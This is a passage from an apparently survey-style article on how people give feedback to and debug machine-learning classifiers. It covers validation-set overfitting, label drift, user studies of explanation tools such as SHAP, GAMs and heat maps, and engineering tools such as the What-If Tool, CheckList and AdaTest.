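| Zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Program's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Double counting wasted part of what people knew, but it did not make the model worse than it had been without feedback. Correcting for it increased the benefit of their feedback by about 40% and improved the predictions for all 22 participants. The correction also reduced the correlation between their feedback and the program's estimates from 0.46 to about zero.

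People do not follow Bayes' theorem exactly. Daee and colleagues note that a slider's starting point can pull answers towards it, an effect called anchoring. Their test had only one round of feedback. In a longer session, the program would have to account for everything the person had seen in earlier rounds.

### Tuning to the errors on display

People can also reuse data without stating an opinion about them, by adjusting a model until its visible errors disappear. Daee and colleagues point out that once a user changes a model in response to its results on a validation set, that set effectively becomes part of the training data.

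This happened to the film review classifiers. Participants saw F1 scores computed on 100 development reviews, which the program did not use for training. F1 on those reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, while F1 on the unseen test reviews slipped. Anyone relying on the displayed scores would have concluded that the feedback was working.

For example, suppose ten words make no real difference to a classifier, but removing each one is equally likely to raise or lower its accuracy by one percentage point on the 100 reviews a user can see. If the user removes only the words whose removal raises accuracy, the classifier will gain about five points on average on those reviews, but none of that gain will carry over to new ones.

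Participants did not follow the scores closely. The scores favoured removing about 26 of the 56 words. Participants removed 28 words, including 14 of those the scores favoured removing, when random choice would have included about 13. The paper's statistical model does show that the scores influenced participants, so a slight preference for changes that improve the display may be enough to make it misleading.

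Penalising complicated models, a standard protection against overfitting, did not solve the problem in the simulations. With a very strong penalty, feedback improved the classifiers, but only because the penalty had already made them so poor. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a method called the reusable holdout, which limits how much each reported score reveals about individual held-out examples so that developers can consult the same set many times. They used a simpler protection themselves, a separate test set that participants never saw.

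### When people change their minds

A person's idea of the right answer often changes as they see more examples. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. Someone labelling pages about cats may accept a page that sells cat posters, then decide 50 pages later that shops do not count. Unless they go back and relabel the earlier page, the training data will contain both answers, and the classifier will be trained on a distinction that nobody intended.

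When nine experts labelled the same pages twice, they changed about 18% of their labels. For six of them, the changes went significantly more in one direction, either from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes", which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted. Careless mistakes on a random 10% or so of the pages in each session could explain the 18%, but they should change about as many labels in one direction as in the other.

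Structured labelling lets people postpone difficult decisions. A person sorting pages into "cat" and "not cat" can create named groups within each category, such as "lions", "blogs" and "cat posters". If the person later decides that posters do not count, moving that group relabels all its pages at once. An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows similar pages to help the person decide.

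Amershi reports that people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more and labelled more consistently than with the ordinary method, and that they preferred it. These results concern the labels. A person can apply a poor definition consistently, so the benefit for a classifier depends on whether the final definition matches what the person needs.

When several people label the data, they may have different ideas of a category from the start. The usual response is to screen out bad workers, which can reject honest work by people who read vague instructions differently. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) instead uses disagreements between crowd workers to find the ambiguous parts of a category, and postpones the final decision about them.

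*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people changed their criteria while grading the outputs of language models. Their early grades may therefore reflect a standard they have since abandoned, so anyone using the grades to tune an automatic grader needs to recheck the early ones.

### Where feedback has helped

Research on interactive tools seldom compares the benefits of different kinds of human input. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 papers from ten years of a leading visualization conference. In tools for developing models, people most often adjusted the settings of the learning algorithm (39 cases), followed by features (28), the selection of examples (25) and the data themselves (20). Counting these changes cannot show which of them improved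 a model, and researchers are more likely to publish tools that seem to work. The paper nevertheless describes its findings as "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of such tools.

Studies that measured performance suggest that feedback is more likely to help when labelled data is scarce. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, choosing features by hand slightly improved classifiers built from 500 examples, had no reliable effect with 1,000 and made them worse with 5,000. *InterActive Feature Selection*, by Raghavan, Madani and Jones, found that feedback on features could add substantially to the benefit of well-chosen labels if someone could identify the most predictive features, but real users can do this only some of the time.

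Having little data also makes the outcome less certain. With 500 examples, the simulated changes in F1 had a standard deviation of about two percentage points, twice as large as with 5,000. The average gain was much smaller than that, so a single user could easily end up with a worse classifier. The 25 human participants also worked with 500 reviews, and they saw no gain on average.

Feedback has helped more when people knew something that the training data did not contain. The crowd workers who deleted authors' names from the religion classifier knew that a name is not evidence of a person's beliefs. The classifier could not have learned this from the discussion posts, because the names predicted the right answer there. In Daee and colleagues' study, people knew from ordinary English that "recommend" matters in a review, while the program's estimate of the word's importance was still uncertain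 after 500 reviews.

It also matters whether people can recognise a bad result. Crayons users could see at once when a brushstroke had made the classifier label half the background as skin, while the news readers probably could not tell that their recommendations had got worse. In the 2008 email study, participants who took longer between filing messages, or who changed folder assignments more often, ended up with more accurate classifiers. Switching folders also showed them the important words for each one, so they could check whether a word that suited one folder already indicated another.

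## Do inspection tools help people find a model's faults?

People can correct a classifier only if they notice that something is wrong with it, which inspection tools should make easier. People who try these tools usually like them, but their approval is weak evidence that the tools expose faults. In the ModelTracker experiment, participants preferred the tool's display but did not build better models with it.

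### What a fair test needs

A fair test of an inspection tool uses a model with a fault that the experimenter already knows about. Otherwise, nobody can tell a discovery from a false alarm or count the faults that participants missed. The task needs a right answer, such as the cause of the fault. Some participants should work with a plain alternative, such as a list of predictions, because people find some faults without the tool. The experimenter also has to measure what participants found, not just how much they liked the tool or how confident they felt.

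Patel and colleagues' experiment with Gestalt met all these conditions, since it used planted bugs, compared Gestalt with another environment and counted the causes that students named. Such experiments are still uncommon. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) urges researchers to test explanations on practical tasks, including debugging. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models and datasets with misleading clues.

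People's opinions can fail to reflect differences in their performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received explanations they could act on had an average error of 2.52 per selection, compared with 2.87 for those who received no explanations and 3.05 for those whose explanations contained nothing useful. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session. The task was not to find a classifier's faults, but satisfaction could also fail to reflect performance in that task.

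Some recent evaluations still depend on opinions. In the user study for *CLEAR* (2025), a tool that groups the recurring errors of language models, participants report how much they trust its output. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a system that detects unusual entries in computer logs. Seven participants in its user study either ignored the visual displays or found them unhelpful. Such feedback can reveal that a display has failed, because nobody learns from a display they do not use, but high ratings cannot show that it has worked.

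### Explaining faults away

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, watched 12 professional data scientists explore models through an interactive display. The models were generalised additive models (GAMs), which have the form

prediction = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

where β₀ is a constant and each *f* is a curve that shows how much one feature adds or subtracts. In a classifier, the sum is a score that a further step converts to a probability. A partial dependence plot summarises a model by averaging, but a GAM's curves are the model itself, so a user can add up their heights to get the exact prediction. Gamut also shows these contributions for single cases. In one example, two houses had predicted prices of about $190,000 each, but the quality of the building added $22,295 to one price and took $14,340 off the other.

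In Hohman and colleagues' study of Gamut, all 12 participants answered the prepared questions about two models and wanted to use the tool on their own data. They kept forming new hypotheses as they explored, but they were "eager to rationalize explanations" without asking whether the explanations were correct. The researchers planted no faults and had no comparison tool, so they could not measure how often this habit would lead someone to overlook a problem.

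For their study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults for this purpose. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalized additive model (GAM) with its curves, and the other five had a model made of many decision trees, with explanations from a program called SHAP.

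SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features. In principle, it adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. The bank's email has a junk score of 0.80 with both "account" and "password", 0.40 with only "account", 0.30 with only "password" and 0.10 with neither. Adding "account" raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The share of "password" is 0.30, and the two shares add up to the rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

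The researchers chose six common problems from interviews with other data scientists and asked a question related to each.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different job labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
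| Arbitrary categories | Grouped working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked if the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants were best at noticing old data and too few examples, where the question itself hinted at the problem. With 11 participants and four faults in the data, there were 44 chances to notice a fault, and participants noticed something in 11 of them. That count is generous, because the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet on average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

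The false ages produced a spike at 38, much as imputed glucose values had produced a dip in Prospector's curve. One participant saw the spike and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools for being popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw normal displays, and the rest saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged names had less confidence in the model. But they were no more likely to express suspicion of the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds of people leaned towards deploying it.

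Many participants had misread the displays. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in explanations of single predictions, and about half did not understand it at all. People read the GAM displays more accurately than the SHAP ones, and with less mental effort. Every participant in both studies had a display, so the studies show that people can miss faults while using these tools, but not whether people would have found more or fewer without them.

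### When visible workings distract people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included a comparison that Kaur's studies lacked. Its four experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, kept the predictions the same but varied whether the model used two or eight features and whether participants saw its weights or only the inputs and the prediction. The model was a weighted sum of the features and predicted apartment prices in New York, so it was not a classifier.

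The model's obvious weakness was that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the model predicted a price that was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result.

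The weights helped people predict what the model would do, at least when it had only two features, but not decide when to trust it. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have made smaller errors, on average, if they had accepted the model's price every time.

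In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. This time, showing them the model's weights did not affect how well they corrected its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments, and that looking at the apartments before seeing the model had prevented this.

The researchers tested the idea with 800 more people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw no warning, those who could see the model's weights again made worse estimates. The warning led people with and without visible weights to correct the model more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. The warning worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real tool would need a reliable way to detect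 them.

These participants were pricing apartments, whereas the researchers had used the visible weights to debug the model. They used the weight on bathrooms to pick an apartment likely to expose the mistake. Seeing how a model works can therefore help someone who is looking for a weakness, even if it distracts someone who is using the model to judge one case after another.

### Heat maps and planted faults

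Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps that colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) checked which faults such maps could reveal. In one test, they placed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of bamboo. A classifier trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animals, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

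The heat maps did not reveal wrong labels. When the researchers reversed 10% of the training labels, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a model trained with the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. In a separate test, some methods produced almost the same maps after the researchers reset the network's upper layers, destroying much of what it had learned.

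The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heat map. They said whether they would recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

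Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They did so mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom because of the heat maps. This strategy works only if the person can recognise the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a field they do not know.

### A misleading clue that nobody has mentioned

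Every picture in the background test contained the clue. Developers often face a harder problem. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A heat map can highlight the tag only if the developer examines an X-ray that has it, and the developer might not choose one until they suspect that the tag matters.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three artificial clues: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a clue, they added the clue to images from other classes. They counted the model as faulty if its prediction changed to the class associated with the clue for more than 85% of those images.

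They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. They warned only some participants about possible misleading clues. Some participants saw heat maps, some saw concept scores, and others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on an idea that a person has defined with examples, such as stripes. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each model, on the same five-point scale.

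| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A useful display should lower the rating of the faulty model but not that of the sound one. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without prior knowledge of the clue, but these two displays seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the model. Only concept scores combined with a warning brought its median below 3. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

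Heat maps can also cause false alarms. In tests on X-rays and dog photographs, the maps often highlighted a tag even when the model ignored it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs to remove it from the image and check whether the prediction changes. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew to look for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown clues after all, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation. A good score could show that an explanation contains traces of a clue, but testing whether people would notice those traces requires another study with human participants.

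### Groups of errors that suggest the wrong cause

A program can group similar errors together, which may help people spot patterns. Each group is a slice, a subset of the data with something in common, such as photographs of trains in snow. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices lead people to true beliefs about a model. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether people could describe the images in a slice, without checking whether the model did worse on other images that fit the description.

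Researchers used a model that detected objects in everyday photographs and two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, that find slices with many errors. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs, without knowing how the researchers had made them. For each group, the students described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly.

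The researchers collected new photographs that matched each description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that match the description

The researchers counted a hypothesis as true if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For example, if the model detects 80% of all trains, a hypothesis about snow is true only if the model detects fewer than 60% of trains in snow. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

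| Source of the photographs | True hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Students found both programs' slices easier to describe than random errors, and the descriptions fitted about as many photographs in Domino's slices as in PlaneSpot's. An evaluation based on ease of description would therefore have rated the two programs about the same.

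A hypothesis could fit nearly the whole slice and still be false. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were true, almost the same as the 61% for all slices from the two programs. Suppose a model misses 20% of trains in snow and 20% of trains everywhere else. From 100 photographs of trains in snow, a program that looks for errors may pick out the 20 in which the model missed the train. Every image in the slice then shows snow and an undetected train, so snow looks like the cause. The other 80 photographs, in which the model detected the train, would correct this impression, but they are not in the slice.

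Students also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students saw each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the slices and all different for 30%. Some students wanted to search for more images to test their ideas. Johnson and colleagues recommend building such searches into the tools, especially searches for examples that contradict the user's hypothesis.

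### A comparison with a spreadsheet

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) tested *ExCritique*'s interactive views on a newer kind of model that answers questions about images and explains its answers in words. Automatic scores rate each explanation, for example by the share of its claims that the image supports. A user can select a range on each score's chart, combine the ranges and open the matching examples. This way, a user could find convincing explanations for wrong answers.

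Sixteen researchers and practitioners, mostly doctoral students, looked for faulty explanations and questionable scores. They spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a display like a spreadsheet, which contained the same kinds of information and let them sort the examples but not filter them through the charts.

| Average per person | ExCritique | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 |
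| Possible problems flagged | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

The difference in flagged problems was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). Participants rated the spreadsheet slightly more usable, so measuring only usability would have missed ExCritique's possible advantage.

The study used a fair baseline, but the researchers did not know in advance which examples were faulty and did not check the flagged ones afterwards. Filters make it easy to find examples with odd combinations of scores. If people flagged more of these because they looked suspicious, some of the extra problems may have been false alarms. Filters seem to speed up the search for possible problems, but the study does not show how many of the problems people found were real.

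### What tool builders reply

Tool builders can object that a short session with an unfamiliar model differs greatly from an expert's daily work. Hossain and colleagues expect ExCritique's advantage to grow with practice, and one participant said that finding problems became easy after a slow start. Kaur and colleagues also accept that longer studies might reveal different behaviour. Their survey partly supports the objection, because people with more machine learning experience read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

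People might find more faults as they gain experience with a tool, but we lack evidence that they do. ModelTracker's users kept using it for six months, but nobody counted the faults they found or missed. In Kaur's survey, one person with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in a scrambled display. Practice also cannot solve every problem, because even an expert reader of heat maps cannot find a hospital tag in images that do not contain it.

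Builders can also cite discoveries from real projects. Inspection revealed that the New York hospital's model relied on diagnoses that arrived too late, and that the leaf disease network relied on the gel. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture detection model that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. These cases show that people can find serious faults that nobody planted, which laboratory studies with artificial clues cannot show.

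Yet success stories leave out the faults that people overlooked, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. The people in them also had advantages that most laboratory participants lacked. The leaf researchers already doubted their network's high accuracy, and the hospital team included a doctor. They were more like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned about misleading clues. Field cases are good evidence for giving inspection tools to people who know the subject and have a reason to doubt the model, but weaker evidence that a tool will alert someone who suspects nothing.

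### Which faults people have found

The evidence that inspection tools help people find a model's faults is strongest for displays that link results to the examples behind them, such as Gestalt and Domino's slices. But about a quarter of the hypotheses students formed from Domino's slices were false.

| Kind of fault | Display | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in data or code | Raw data linked to features and predictions | People found more than with ordinary tools |
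| Poor performance on a group of images | Slices of similar errors | One program helped significantly, and another did not |
| Plainly wrong predictions | Predicted labels beside familiar images | People noticed them, mostly without using the heat maps |
| A visible clue that people know about | Concept scores | People tended to reject the faulty model |
| A clue that nobody has mentioned | Heat maps, concept scores or influential training images | People had some doubts at most |
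| Badly prepared data | GAM curves or SHAP scores | Most people missed the faults, with no baseline for comparison |

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to some X-rays, remove it from others and compare the predictions. Without a specific suspicion, a developer would do better to start with the errors and the raw data, ask a subject expert to look at them, and test any apparent pattern on new examples.

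## How did these ideas reach the tools engineers use to debug models?

Starting in 2018, Uber, Google and Microsoft published inspection tools for engineers' everyday work. The papers on these tools cite several of the earlier research systems, and some share authors with the papers on those systems. A citation shows only that the developers knew about an earlier system, so they may have come up with the same feature independently.

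### Comparing models where they disagree

Engineers often have several candidate models with similar accuracy. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool from Uber that compares such models in pairs, using only their inputs and outputs. Engineers use it in a cycle of inspection, explanation and refinement. They look for suspicious predictions and form a hypothesis about them, compare the features of those examples with the features of others, then change the model and test the hypothesis.

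An engineer can use Manifold to compare an old and a new junk filter. It plots each message as a point. The old filter's label sets the horizontal position, with junk to the right of centre and normal messages to the left. The new filter's label sets the vertical position, with junk above centre and normal messages below. Points further from the centre have higher prediction scores. The filters agree on messages in the upper right and lower left, and disagree on the rest. Colour shows which messages are actually junk, so the engineer can select, for example, those that the old filter labels correctly but the new one labels incorrectly with a high score.

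In one demonstration, a data scientist had 12 models that predicted which of three authors had written a passage from a horror story. The scientist selected passages that a neural network had confidently but wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft and that a naive Bayes model had classified correctly. Most were by Edgar Allan Poe, and their most frequent word was "old", which Lovecraft also used often. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the word or giving it less weight, but they do not report retraining a model to see whether this helps. It may not, since removing suspicious-looking words did not improve the classifiers overall in the film review study by Wu, Weld and Heer.

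In another demonstration, the user completed the cycle with models that predicted demand for rental bikes. The user built new features from the differences between cases where the two best models overestimated demand and cases where they underestimated it. The error measure fell from 0.357 to 0.341. Ten practitioners at the company gave favourable feedback, though two data scientists found the plot confusing at first. Nobody compared their results with those of people using other tools.

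Zhang and colleagues cite ModelTracker, Prospector, ManiMatrix and EluciDebug. They designed the paired plot partly because Squares, ModelTracker's multiclass successor, shows each model's results separately.

### Editing an example and finding its nearest opposite

Google's What-If Tool has the best-documented connection to the early systems. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe ModelTracker as one of the systems closest in spirit to theirs. They say their tool differs mainly in its focus on hypothetical cases, fairness and groups defined by several features at once. It is also a standalone tool that works with other organisations' models. They also call Prospector similar, but say it relies on independent features, while theirs lets people analyse several features that may be correlated.

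In the running example, two models predict whether someone in the 1994 census data earned at least $50,000. A neural network gave one person with a capital gain of $3,411 a high-income score of 0.336. When the user changed the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

The user can also ask for the nearest counterfactual, the most similar example in the data with a different prediction. For this person, it was someone slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gain. A partial dependence plot explained why this seemed to contradict the first test. The network gave low scores to people with small gains and higher scores to people with large gains or none.

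To find the nearest counterfactual, the tool adds up the differences between two examples' features. For a numeric feature, the difference is the gap between the values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, it is zero if the values match and otherwise the probability that two random examples have the same value. If the standard deviation of age is 14 years, a gap of seven years adds 0.5, as does a difference in sex if the data contain equal numbers of men and women. But if a categorical feature has 100 equally common values, a mismatch adds only 0.01.

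This rule matters for one of the paper's case studies. Students at MIT trained a classifier on Boston police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person they had stopped. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most important feature. Their observation does suggest that changing the officer could change the prediction. But because the data includes many officers, a different officer adds almost nothing to the distance, so the tool is more likely to select these examples than ones that differ in age or race. Ranking the features would require a separate test. The results also describe the students' model, and the police may have made their decisions differently.

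The nearest counterfactual comes from the dataset, so its combination of features is at least possible. The tool's partial dependence plots, like Prospector's, can still include impossible combinations when features are correlated.

### One threshold or two?

The What-If Tool can also set a different decision threshold for each group of people. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. The table shows how many applicants in each group have each prediction score, with the number who would repay in brackets.

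| Score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 (2) | 10 (4) | 30 (18) | 40 (36) |
| Group B | 60 (6) | 15 (6) | 15 (9) | 10 (9) |

The lender could use one threshold for everyone. It could instead aim for equal opportunity, approving the same share of those who would repay in each group, or for demographic parity, approving the same share of all applicants in each group.

| Rule | Threshold, A / B | Approved, A / B | Repayers approved, A / B | Correct decisions |
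|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.50 / 0.50 | 70 / 25 | 90% / 60% | 159 of 200 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.75 / 0.50 | 40 / 25 | 60% / 60% | 153 of 200 |
| Demographic parity | 0.75 / 0.25 | 40 / 40 | 60% / 80% | 150 of 200 |

In this example, equal opportunity helps nobody in group B. The lender achieves it by refusing 30 more people in group A, 18 of whom would have repaid. Demographic parity gives loans to 15 more people in group B, but people who would repay are then less likely to be approved if they are in group A. Under both rules, the lender refuses people in group A who score 0.6 and approves people in group B with the same score, although 60% of people with that score would repay in either group. The tool can calculate the thresholds, but the user has to decide which of these inequalities matters most.

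These options come from fairness research. Wexler and colleagues wanted to generalise an earlier visualisation by Hardt, Viégas and Wattenberg, and took the term "equal opportunity" from a paper by Hardt and others. Their summary defines the term by the people the model predicts to be positive, while Hardt's definition, used here, concerns the people who are actually positive. The tool also finds a threshold based on how much worse one type of error is than the other. This resembles ManiMatrix, which Wexler and colleagues do not cite.

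### What engineers found with the What-If Tool

The other two case studies involve models that predict numbers. One researcher saw that a feature's partial dependence plot was flat for every example, though the feature should have mattered. A bug was keeping the feature from reaching the model in live use. A software engineer comparing two medical models found that one set of training data had the first and last measurements swapped. Ordinary error figures had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared the test data. As with Prospector, readers cannot tell from such case studies how many faults users missed.

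Wexler and colleagues originally hoped to serve journalists and activists as well. After trials, they restricted the audience to people with some machine learning experience, because users need a trained model and a dataset. In an early version, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the points on the screen. Users found this confusing, so the designers replaced the points with confusion matrices and curves. Stumpf and colleagues' email users had also complained about too many changes at once.

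### Finding groups with many errors

Editing examples one by one does not show how common a problem is. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) argued that single scores and confusion matrices also hide important failures. Their system, Pandora, used a decision tree to show which features are associated with a model's errors. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) calls Pandora effective, but notes that it relies on a clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups.

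This research led to Microsoft's Error Analysis. According to Microsoft's *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities* (2021), the company added the tool to its internal AI infrastructure in 2019, before releasing it publicly. The tool marks every prediction as right or wrong, then builds a tree that separates the two, much as the trees in Crayons separated skin from background. For each group in the tree, it shows the number of examples, the error rate and the group's share of all errors.

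Nushi (2021), in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, demonstrates error analysis with a small income model that was wrong for 23.65% of people. Among married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above 4,401, it was wrong for 96.77%. That group could be very small, since 30 errors among 31 people would give the same rate. In a dataset of 10,000 people, those 30 would be only about 1% of the model's errors. The tree also searches many possible groups, so the worst group's error rate may be partly due to chance. A developer should check it on new examples before acting.

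Each group contains both correct predictions and errors, which helps users avoid blaming snow for errors that are just as common without it. Users can then open individual examples, edit them or view their ICE curves.

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) brought similar functions together for models that process text. The paper cites Manifold and the What-If Tool, which three of its authors had also worked on. Users can select errors from a confusion matrix, save them as a slice, view LIME explanations and edit the text. In one example, a model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. When the right answer was a worker in a male-dominated occupation, the model was correct 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% of the time with female ones.

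### Tests for skills instead of samples

Slices can reveal only the failures that existing data contain. Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for the word "not" and found 56 examples. Their sentiment classifier got all of them right, which might suggest that it could handle negation.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues showed in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) why such a conclusion can be wrong. They tested a classifier of the same type, trained on the same collection of reviews. It was 91.5% accurate on held-out reviews that contained negation, but it misclassified 84.8% of simple sentences that ended with a negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

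In their method, CheckList, developers list the skills a task requires, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and then write up to three kinds of test for each skill. The table shows examples, with failure rates for Google's commercial sentiment classifier in late 2019.

| Test | Example | Expected result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Classify "I didn't love the food" and similar sentences | The correct label | 76.4% |
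| Invariance | Replace a place name in a tweet | The same sentiment | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame" to a tweet | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

The last two kinds need no labels, because they compare the model's predictions before and after a change. Templates make tests quick to write. One template with three negations, ten verbs and ten nouns produces 300 sentences.

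Microsoft's sentiment team already tested its product extensively, but in about five hours with CheckList it found many bugs it hadn't known about. The researchers also ran a controlled study in which 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six had a list of skills, and six had the list and templates.

| Average per person | No help | List of skills | List and templates |
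|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list of skills, so knowing what to test seems to have mattered more than producing thousands of sentences. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals. Each failed test counted as a bug, so one fault could count more than once.

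### Writing tests with a language model

Even with templates, people have to think of the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, which uses a language model to generate many of them. The user starts with a few tests on a topic. GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones, and the program runs them on the model under test and lists the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests, which then serve as examples for the next round.

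A sentiment classifier correctly gave one user's first sentence, "This is not good", no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier scored as 0.94 positive.

Ten experts tested two models with both AdaTest and CheckList, spending eight minutes on each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another study, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped, but the researchers estimate that it could explain at most a 2.5-fold improvement.

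The participants' judgement still mattered. Half were progressive and half conservative, and they wrote statements for both sides. Other people from the relevant side were about twice as likely to say they might post a statement if its writer shared their politics. A language model can supply more tests, but testing still needs testers who know what the affected people would say.

With AdaTest, developers can also steer a model by retraining it on the tests it failed. These repairs can cause new errors. One model, retrained to stop labeling neutral statements about immigration as negative, began to label strongly negative ones neutral. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore repeat the search for failures after each repair. In their comparison on a difficult set of question pairs, the original model's accuracy was 44.4%. Training on CheckList examples lowered it to 32.9%, while AdaTest raised it to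 53.8%. On ordinary held-out questions, both methods lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to images, which the program retrieves based on the user's description.

### Keeping slices and tests across versions

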